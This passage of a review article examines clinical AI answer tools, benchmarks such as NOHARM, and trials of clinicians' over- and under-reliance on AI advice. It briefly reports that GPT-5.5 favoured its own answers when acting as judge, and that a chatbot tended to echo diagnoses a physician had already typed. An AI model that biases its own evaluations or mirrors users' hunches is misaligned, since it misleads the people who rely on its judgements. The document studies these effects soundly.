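The ratings are also fairly weak evidence of answer quality. The typical physician spent about two minutes on a comparison and had no reference answer to check against. Physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and more complete, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality, but physicians in this main analysis saw the answers without their citations, so they must have judged the sources by what the text mentioned. A smaller group who saw the citations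 gave similar ratings.

Each study took questions from users of the kind of tool that did best in it. NYU physicians had written their questions for a version of GPT and tended to keep them short, while the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because both groups also used questions from HealthBench. On those questions, the general models did better in the NYU study, where three AI models scored the answers, and OpenEvidence did better in the other study, where physicians scored them. The choice of judge may therefore matter a great deal. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 in particular favoured its own answers when it acted as judge, although the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

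Neither study shows whether retrieval itself helps, because both compared whole products, which differ in their underlying models, their hidden instructions and the length and style of their answers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every system could look things up, so it compared specialized search with general search. The NYU result shows that a good medical library is not enough to make a tool better than its rivals. To measure the library's value, researchers would have to run the same model on the same questions with and without it.

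### What the answers leave out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked how often AI advice could hurt a patient if a physician simply followed it. They started from 100 written consultations at Stanford, in which primary care physicians had asked specialists about real patients. They changed details to protect the patients' identities and made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice.

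For each case, at least three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, with higher scores for actions that belong in the plan. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if every rater gave the action a 9, for an omission, or a 1, for a commission.

One patient with advanced melanoma had reacted to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab with unstable blood pressure and violent shivering, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested continuing more slowly, with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

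The main score combines precision, the share of the recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mild, moderate and severe errors are weighted 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for four actions, and omitting one would be a severe error, omitting another a moderate error, and omitting either of the other two a mild error. The total weight is 34. Suppose also that two answers to this case recommend nothing inappropriate. The first omits only the most important action, so its recall is 10/34, or 29%, and its F1 is 0.45. The second includes only the most important action, so its recall is 24/34, or 71%, and its F1 is 0.83, although it omits three actions instead of one.

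Across 20 general or medical language models and four retrieval-augmented clinical tools, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The figure was 76.6% in an earlier version of the paper. The automatic grader was strict and often marked advice as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told. Even so, a physician who treats such an answer as a complete plan could miss something important that checking its citations would not reveal.

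The four clinical tools came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that they made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the other models. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. The clinical tools' scores also fell less when irrelevant details of a case changed.

Of the three comparisons, NOHARM deserves the most weight. Its cases did not come from users of any of the products, and specialists had decided which actions were appropriate before the grader scored the answers. The grader was Gemini, a general model, so any bias should have favoured the general models. But the result does not isolate the effect of retrieval. When the researchers added instructions to be complete, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the clinical tools already had carefully written instructions.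 The clinical tools scored higher with either prompt, but some of their advantage may come from other differences in how companies built them.

Clinicians may also get worse answers than these scores suggest. The researchers tested the four tools through a direct software connection, but when they typed some of the cases into the ordinary products by hand, every tool tested both ways scored lower. They ran the manual tests in April and May 2026 and the automated ones in May and June, so updates may explain some of the difference.

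### When physicians used the advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. They wrote two using conventional resources and no AI, two using the general model GPT-5.4, and two using any resource they liked, including clinical answer tools. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

This is better evidence of improved decisions than ALLIANCE provides, but the tool everyone received was a general chatbot, not a retrieval-augmented clinical tool. In the condition where physicians chose their own resources, only some resources were associated with better plans. Because of that choice, a better score may reflect the physician or the case rather than the tool.

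The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the best models working alone. The physicians sent GPT-5.4 an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4 alone, evidently because each had included appropriate actions that the other had missed.

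In ALLIANCE, physicians followed too much bad advice, whereas here they did not use good advice. The difference may be partly due to the tasks. A physician who doesn't know what causes hearing loss and red eyes may simply adopt the diagnosis shown on the screen, but a management plan has many parts, and some are easy to leave out.

### Searching patients' records

Clinicians also need facts about the patient, which may be scattered over years of notes. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial of the Duke tool. The 20 participants, from seven specialties, completed realistic tasks on 200 structured cases, each working at some times with Scout and at others with the record system alone.

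Tasks took 37.6% less time with Scout, and participants reported less mental demand and effort. Experts who did not know which method participants had used found that work done with Scout was non-inferior in accuracy, completeness and relevance, meaning that any loss of quality was smaller than a limit the researchers had set. This does not mean that quality improved. The team that ran the trial also developed Scout.

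During a pilot with over 200 users and 6,600 interactions, a language model checked Scout's answers and flagged few errors. When people reviewed some of the answers, they found that the patient's chart supported most of the claims the model had flagged, so those flags were false alarms. The review did not show how many real errors the model missed. After the pilot, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 provider accounts in July 2026.

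A tool that searches patient records can mislead a doctor if the record is wrong. For example, it might accurately cite a 2015 note that lists a penicillin allergy, even though a later test ruled the allergy out. The evidence card would help only if the doctor noticed the date and looked for a newer record.

Scout searches one patient's record at a time. A tool could instead find similar past patients, read their notes and summarize how they fared, much as similar-case retrieval does with scans. This would have the same problems as counting similar scans, and comparing treatments adds another. Suppose the tool finds ten past patients with similar lung scarring. Four of the six who took steroids got worse, compared with one of the four who didn't. Doctors may have given steroids to the patients who were already declining, which could make the drug look harmful even if it wasn't. The summary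 could be accurate and cite every patient correctly, and still be a bad reason to withhold steroids.

None of the trials of answer tools described so far tested this kind of search. A trial should check the resulting treatment decisions as well as the relevance of the retrieved patients, because doctors may mistake a tidy summary of ten patients for evidence of cause and effect.

### Two trials closer to the question

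The PRECISE trial compared physicians using OpenEvidence with physicians using ChatGPT running GPT-4. *OpenEvidence's PRECISE Trial*, a blog post from OpenEvidence's competitor iatroX, reports that internal medicine physicians at different stages of training solved written cases in one online session of about 90 minutes. Evaluators who did not know which tool each physician had used scored the physicians' reasoning. The trial also measured speed and confidence.

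A copy of the registry entry, *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*, lists the trial as completed on December 30, 2025, with 27 participants. Another copy, *physician response evaluation with contextual insights vs standard engines*, lists a planned enrollment of 56. With 13 or 14 physicians per group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, such as one that would lift the average physician above about 86% of those in the other group. A finding of no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the groups perform equally. GPT-4 is also several generations older than the models in the NYU study, so even a clearly better result for OpenEvidence would not establish which tool to use now.

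*A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)*, from the University of California, San Francisco, has a more useful design for judging retrieval. It will test a program that checks AI-written care plans against a library of full-text evidence and warns the clinician about hazards for that patient. The trial will take place in primary care for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers will compare the program with AI care plans that have other safety guardrails but no such check, and with care without AI. They will measure how many real hazards the program catches, how many of its warnings are false, and how often clinicians accept the warnings.

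## Why clinicians follow wrong advice

In the ALLIANCE trial, physicians often followed an answer tool when it was wrong. This is usually called automation bias, but clinicians can follow wrong advice for several reasons, some of them sensible. Nearly all the research on these reasons used AI tools that state a conclusion without retrieving anything.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes the bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them.

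Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice. For example, software labels the hazy, meshed chest CT as idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and the radiologist reports this diagnosis even though the patient keeps pigeons and the haze fits an allergic lung disease better. The bias can also lead to errors of omission, in which the clinician misses something because the software did not flag it, such as a small nodule behind the heart. NOHARM used the same two terms for faults in the advice itself, but here they describe the clinician's mistakes.

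*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of an AI's predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, or missed disease. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### A tool that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a tool names the right disease for 95% of patients, and a busy doctor follows it in a case where it is wrong. The wrong outcome alone doesn't show automation bias, which would mean that the doctor checked the tool's answer too little.

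Suppose a doctor working alone would correctly diagnose 800 of 1,000 such patients. Following the tool every time would lead to 50 wrong diagnoses, compared with 200 if the doctor ignored it. If the doctor instead checked every answer, and each check took five minutes and caught half of the tool's errors, the doctor would spend 83 hours to catch 25 errors, or more than three hours for each. That may be worthwhile for a suspected cancer, but hardly for a mild rash.

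However, the 95% is an average, and the doctor often knows more about the particular patient. Suppose that for 60 of the 1,000 patients, something in the record plainly conflicts with the tool's answer, and that the tool is wrong for 30 of them. Checking only these 60 answers takes five hours and catches 15 of the 30 errors, or one every 20 minutes. The tool is right for 98% of the other 940 patients.

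A doctor who follows the tool for one of the 940 has made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong, but following it for one of the 60 without a second look shows automation bias. Researchers therefore need to know what evidence the doctor had, as well as whether the final answer was wrong.

Real clinicians can face odds much like these. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the middle ear and could revise their answers after seeing a program's diagnosis. They disagreed with the program at first in 499 of 1,300 readings and switched to its diagnosis in 395 of these. They were right 95.9% of the time when they switched, but only 31.7% of the time when they rejected its diagnosis. Overall, they corrected 384 errors and turned 46 right diagnoses into wrong ones, so deferring to this program was mostly a good decision.

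The professors in that study accepted the program's diagnosis in 65.8% of disagreements, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. Experts may resist advice more, or the professors may have had better grounds for disagreeing.

Clinicians may also follow advice to protect themselves legally. In a randomized experiment reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, German physicians rated how reasonable another physician's decision was. When the AI had recommended standard care, they gave an average rating of 6.03 to a physician who accepted the advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that US doctors who depart from AI advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors who defer for this reason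 may follow advice they doubt, which is a problem of incentives rather than bias.

### Anchoring and confirmation

Anchoring means sticking too closely to a first idea about a case, wherever it came from. If doctors see a tool's answer before they have formed a view, they may anchor on it, and the result looks the same as automation bias. Researchers can separate the two by asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the tool's answer. Doctors who anchor on their own diagnosis will then probably resist wrong advice.

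*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports a pilot study in which general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw a diagnosis supposedly made by an AI, then answered again. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29. Confidence rose by 5.7 points. Because the doctors had already given their own answers, anchoring on a first impression cannot explain why they abandoned correct ones.

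Confirmation seeking means looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A radiologist who wrongly suspects fibrosis may stop looking as soon as the software also suggests it, just as they might after reading a textbook page on fibrosis. The error starts with the radiologist, and the software only makes it harder to correct.

Chatbots make it easier for doctors to confirm what they already suspect, because the answers depend on what the doctor types. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 US physicians. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the chatbot's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's list, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A chatbot's agreement with a hunch the doctor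 has already mentioned is therefore weaker evidence than the doctor may think.

### The 2023 mammography experiment

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues ran one of the clearest experiments on automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

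| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists answered correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still made mistakes more than half of the time.

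These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, and some radiologists would have misjudged some of the mammograms without any suggestion. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is also partly a matter of judgement, so radiologists may accept a suggestion that is one category off more readily than a false diagnosis of cancer.

The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system. A tool with a 30% error rate would get ten mammograms in a row right only about 3% of the time, so after ten correct suggestions, a radiologist could reasonably expect fewer errors than the researchers had planted. But the radiologists could also see the mammograms, and reasonable trust alone can't easily explain why the inexperienced ones missed four in five of the wrong suggestions.

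### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists saw a suggestion for every image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2026, studied physicians who could choose whether to consult the AI. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered writing prompts and critically evaluating the output.

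The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use ordinary references as well as recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a general chatbot. Half the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Bihorac describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited the result of an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity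 in the muscles, but the physicians had received no such result.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
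| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The effect is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Because all the physicians took the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but wrong advice still misled some of them.

The averages cover all six cases, including the three with correct recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference came from the altered cases. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis in the altered cases would then still have been right about 62% of the time.

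The trial also had no group without AI, so it could not separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of useful help. The 14-point difference almost certainly includes some of both. In the extreme case, physicians without AI would also have been right in 62% of the altered cases, which would mean that the wrong advice did no harm and the whole difference came from the benefit of good advice.

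### Comparisons with no advice

Other studies did include a comparison without AI, and they also found harm. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested a program that recommended antidepressants. Clinicians' average accuracy score was 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a correct one and 0.299 with a wrong one. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. At these averages, the program would lower clinicians' overall accuracy unless it was right at least about 68% of the time.

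The harm may be smaller when the AI makes its own errors than when researchers plant them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation, an AI program suggested diagnoses during the consultation. Its suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the physicians made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (56.9%). This percentage may overstate how often the physicians relied too heavily on the AI.

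But the researchers also ran the program in the background of consultations where physicians could not see it. It was wrong in 47 of these, and physicians made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40.4%). This rate was about 16 points lower than when physicians could see the program. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), though a study of this size could easily miss a real effect. If the estimates are right, about 70% of the errors that looked like over-reliance would have happened without the AI.

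A patient whose symptoms point to the wrong disease can mislead both a doctor and a program, just as dermatologists and neural networks misdiagnosed some of the same melanomas. But when researchers plant an error, they choose the wrong answer themselves, so fewer clinicians would have reached it on their own.

Planted errors may also be more frequent than real ones. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings with a diagnostic program (2.3%). In 477 readings, they corrected a diagnosis they had got wrong without the program. Even if all 120 wrong predictions had misled them, corrections would have outnumbered new errors by about four to one.

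Error rates of 30% to 50% are unrealistic for a good pathology program but realistic for a tool that diagnoses puzzling patients from a written description, so the experiments should not be dismissed. The primary care program was wrong in 36% of the consultations in which physicians saw its suggestions, and the first choice of the answer tool in ALLIANCE was wrong two-thirds of the time.

### A bias towards machines, or the effect of wrong information?

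Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the name that Qazi and colleagues gave their finding. They argue that wrong information makes doctors' diagnoses worse whether it comes from a machine, a colleague, a textbook or a mislabelled test tube. In their view, the trial shows this ordinary effect rather than a special bias towards machines.

They are right that the trial cannot show whether the source of the advice mattered, because everyone in it received advice from the same source, a chatbot. Dratsch's experiment has the same limitation.

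To settle the question, researchers would need to give clinicians identical advice labelled either "AI" or "human specialist", make some of it wrong under each label, and include a group that gets no advice. Suppose clinicians are right in 70% of cases without advice, in 55% with wrong advice labelled "human specialist", and in 45% with the same wrong advice labelled "AI". Wrong advice would then lower accuracy by 15 percentage points, and the "AI" label would lower it by another 10. If accuracy were 55% under both labels, the "AI" label would have no added effect, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

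In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed physicians chest X-rays with written advice, some of which was inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse whichever label it had.

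This is good evidence for the objection. If anything, the radiologists were biased against the machine, and that bias didn't stop them from following its wrong advice. But the study had only eight cases, its participants were mostly less experienced physicians, and it took place before doctors began using chatbots every day. Their attitudes to AI may have changed a lot since then.

A newer randomized study suggests that labeling advice as AI or human still makes little difference. According to the October news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human.

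Equal adoption rates are evidence against a general preference for machines, but doctors could still be less likely to reject wrong advice when they think it comes from a machine. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. Doctors might adopt 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones under an AI label, but 72 and 8 under a human label. They would adopt 80 in both cases, but follow twice as many wrong recommendations under the AI label. To answer the objection fully, researchers would have to report adoption rates for right and wrong advice separately.

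Together, the two label studies make a strong bias towards machines unlikely. But they vary only the label, and advice from a real AI may differ from human advice in other ways. For example, a colleague who proposed ALS would be unlikely to invent an electromyogram, so physicians may not be in the habit of checking whether a test took place. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a similar concern, that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the content deserves, but found no direct test of it.

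The dispute is partly about the definition of automation bias. As defined here, it means checking a machine's output too little, so a clinician who is equally careless with advice from colleagues can still have it. A doctor who accepted a diagnosis of ALS despite the antibodies and the missing test checked too little, whether or not they would also have accepted it from a senior colleague.

The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If clinicians overtrust machines in particular, hospitals should warn them about machines. If they are bad at resisting wrong information from any source, a course on AI will probably do little, and the accuracy of the advice matters more. Even this general weakness could do more damage when the source is a machine, because a flaw in a popular tool can mislead thousands of doctors, while a mistaken colleague misleads a few.

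### When results contradict the AI

In all of these studies, clinicians had to spot an error from the details of a single case. In practice, they can also see what happens to their patients. If a treatment keeps working for patients the tool predicted wouldn't respond, their doctor should eventually start to doubt the tool.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

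The classification was meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment it helped everyone equally, and in the second it did nothing. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
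| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians' ratings followed the AI's classification in both experiments, even after 60 results that contradicted it. In the second experiment, the physicians gave a useless drug a rating of 67.6 for patients the AI had called highly sensitive. Neither their general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they found this AI had a significant effect on how they treated the two groups of patients, though the researchers checked this only in the first experiment.

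The physicians' choices made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only three untreated for comparison. They treated fewer of the "low sensitivity" patients, so fewer of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of "low sensitivity" patients. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI had been right.

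This explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, in which 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physicians did. But the physicians treated about twice as many "high sensitivity" patients, so they saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in that group and 8 in the other. If they remembered these successes and gave less weight to the untreated patients who also recovered, both the drug and the classification would have seemed to work. Vinas and colleagues call this a causal illusion.

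They also consider a more charitable explanation. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody had told the physicians whether the AI was validated or experimental, and they probably assumed that someone had tested it. This is a reasonable defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of their final ratings, because by then they had seen dozens of results and were asked about the drug's actual effect.

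The experiments don't show that the physicians deferred because the source was an AI, since neither included a group whose classification came from people. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public did a similar task in which the wrong classification was not explicitly described as AI-based, and they made the same mistakes. The source may therefore have mattered little, which again favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view, although a proper test would compare advice labelled as AI-based with advice labelled as human within one group of physicians.

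### Wrong advice from retrieved cases

If eight of ten scans retrieved as similar cases are labelled "fibrosis", they clearly suggest that diagnosis to the radiologist, even though the system doesn't state it. The readers in the Zurich skin study seem to have followed such majorities much as they would stated advice, so wrong labels or bad matches could probably cause errors of commission too.

A single retrieved case could also mislead a clinician, even if most of the other retrieved cases don't share its diagnosis. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* identifies sensitivity to prominent but irrelevant cues as a major source of biased diagnoses, even when no AI is involved. A dramatic old scan that happens to resemble the patient's is a prominent cue. Its verified diagnosis makes it more persuasive, although that diagnosis was verified only for the earlier patient.

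If the retrieved cases have different diagnoses, the radiologist can see that the appearance is ambiguous, which a single stated answer would not show. But the radiologist gets no such warning when all the cases have the same diagnosis for a bad reason, such as the system matching images by scanner rather than by disease.

Errors of omission could be the greater danger, because a radiologist who sees ten plausible matches has no reason to think of a disease that the archive lacks. The Vienna prototype's separate list of possible diseases may help a little.

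Answer tools usually state their conclusions, so the experiments with chatbots apply to them more directly. These tools also add citations, which can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted 92% of wrong answers without a supporting citation but only 35% of those with one.

None of the reader studies of similar-case retrieval described so far deliberately included misleading results, so it is unclear whether search results misled the Berlin radiologists on the orbital scans where their accuracy fell.

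*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) offers a useful method for measuring how AI advice affects clinicians' choices among options the AI did not mention. The experiment placed treatment options for written cases on a grid and divided them into those the AI had mentioned, those next to them on the grid, and all the others. It then compared the choices of critical care physicians with and without the AI. Researchers could similarly check whether a retrieved case of one lung disease makes radiologists more likely to diagnose related diseases that no retrieved case shows.

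A direct test of misleading cases would be fairly simple. Researchers could take scans that radiologists usually get right and replace the search results with similar-looking cases of a different disease. Some radiologists would see these cases, some would see only a sentence naming the same wrong disease, and some would get no help. If the cases reduced accuracy less than the sentence did, that would mean being able to inspect the images offers some protection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 55%, the researchers would need about 160 independent readings per group, slightly more than the 144 in each half of the Berlin study.

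## Why clinicians ignore or stop using these tools

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, when they fail to use correct advice. A low rate of use does not prove under-reliance, because a doctor may not need the tool or may see that its advice is wrong. Most of the evidence again comes from tools that do not retrieve information.

### Unopened, underweighted or rightly rejected

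A doctor may never open a tool, may read its advice but give it too little weight, or may reject the advice for a good reason. Researchers need different data to measure each of these.

Suppose a hospital's tool has a diagnosis ready for 1,000 patients, and software logs show that doctors opened it for 400. To find out whether the tool could have helped with the other 600, researchers would have to save the unopened diagnoses and compare them with verified ones. If doctors misdiagnosed 120 of the 600 and the tool was right about 70 of those 120, opening it could have prevented at most 70 errors.

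To measure how much weight doctors give the tool's advice, researchers have to record each doctor's diagnosis before and after the doctor sees it. Suppose that for 60 of the 400 patients, the tool is right and the doctor's first diagnosis is wrong, and the doctor keeps the wrong diagnosis for 25 of them. For another 30, the doctor is right at first and the tool is wrong, and the doctor keeps the right diagnosis for 24. A log that counted only rejected advice would show 49 rejections, without showing that the doctor was right to reject the advice in 24 of those cases.

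Verifying a diagnosis doesn't show whether a doctor was reasonable to reject it when the tool suggested it. A doctor may reject a diagnosis because the tool's output didn't account for a blood test, and the diagnosis may still turn out to be right. To judge whether the rejection was reasonable, other doctors would have to review it using only the information available at the time.

Few studies collect all of this. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested how emergency physicians responded to AI alerts about pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. When physicians had missed a subtle case, the alert led them to order a CT about two-thirds of the time. The alerts were all correct, so physicians seem to have under-relied on them in the remaining third of cases, though some may have accepted the diagnosis without wanting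 a CT. Without wrong alerts, the study could not measure how well physicians reject bad advice.

### An emergency department tool that doctors stopped opening

A 2026 paper in Nature Medicine evaluated SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models, over four weeks in a busy emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But physicians' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

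Physicians also opened the software less often as their shifts went on. The odds fell by 28% with each additional hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, physicians who opened it for 60% of patients in their first hour would open it for about 29% in the fifth and 13% in the eighth.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but physicians late in a shift may also have more patients waiting or be busy handing patients over. Fatigue within a shift also can't easily explain the fall over four weeks, unless the physicians became more tired from week to week. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which patients the tool was useful for. They used it selectively, and the odds of use were about three times as high in cases with a radiology consultation.

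Physicians may even have been sensible to stop using SHAKED in many cases. They would often have done what an appropriate recommendation advised anyway. If 95 of the 99 appropriate outputs contained nothing new to physicians, opening the tool for every patient would have been a poor use of time on a busy shift. The reviewers' ratings do not show how often SHAKED would have corrected a mistake, so we can't infer the amount of under-reliance from the fall in use.

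Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units (p = 0.99). Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Low use would make any benefit hard to detect. If physicians opened the tool for half their patients and saved 20 minutes each time, the average stay would fall by only 10 minutes, or about 3%. Length of stay also depends on things the tool cannot change, such as how soon a hospital bed becomes free.

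The comparison between the units may not have been entirely fair either. A registry entry on Syfrah appears to describe the same study, at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, and lists it as observational, with length of stay as the primary outcome. If this is the right entry, researchers did not randomly assign patients to the units, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Less burnout with a tool that clinicians mostly ignored

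In August 2026, Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted a randomized trial of a tool from Epic, which makes electronic record systems. The tool summarizes a patient's record before a visit but does not suggest diagnoses. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that 284 outpatient clinicians took part for 90 days, some with the tool and some without.

The software automatically wrote 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. The group that had the tool included about 142 clinicians, so each interacted with fewer than one summary per day on average. The percentage of summaries they interacted with fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third, and the percentage of clinicians who used the tool at all in a given month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%.

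Yet the clinicians with the tool reported a task load 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale and a burnout score 0.20 points lower on a four-point scale. The tool saved only 1.2 seconds per charting encounter, so time savings cannot explain the improvement.

One possible explanation is that clinicians read the summaries mainly for patients with long, confusing records, where a summary would save the most effort. The tool also generated summaries for simple visits, and skipping those is not under-reliance. Another is that clinicians felt better partly because they had received something new. According to the trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, clinicians knew which group they were in and reported their own task load, and burnout was only an exploratory outcome. Clinicians reported feeling better, but the trial can't separate the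 effect of the summaries from the effect of getting a new tool.

The improvement is not unusually large. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which two programs that listen to visits and draft the notes lowered physicians' task load by 39.9 and 31.7 points on the same kind of scale. These programs do work the physician would otherwise have to do, whereas a summary may give the physician one more text to check.

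Clinicians had reason to check the tools' output. In the Epic trial, 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which covered a similar tool, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries. They gave positive feedback 71 times but pointed out 46 omissions and 5 invented facts. A physician who has to read the whole record to find what a summary omitted may reasonably skip the summary.

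### How much weight radiologists gave an AI

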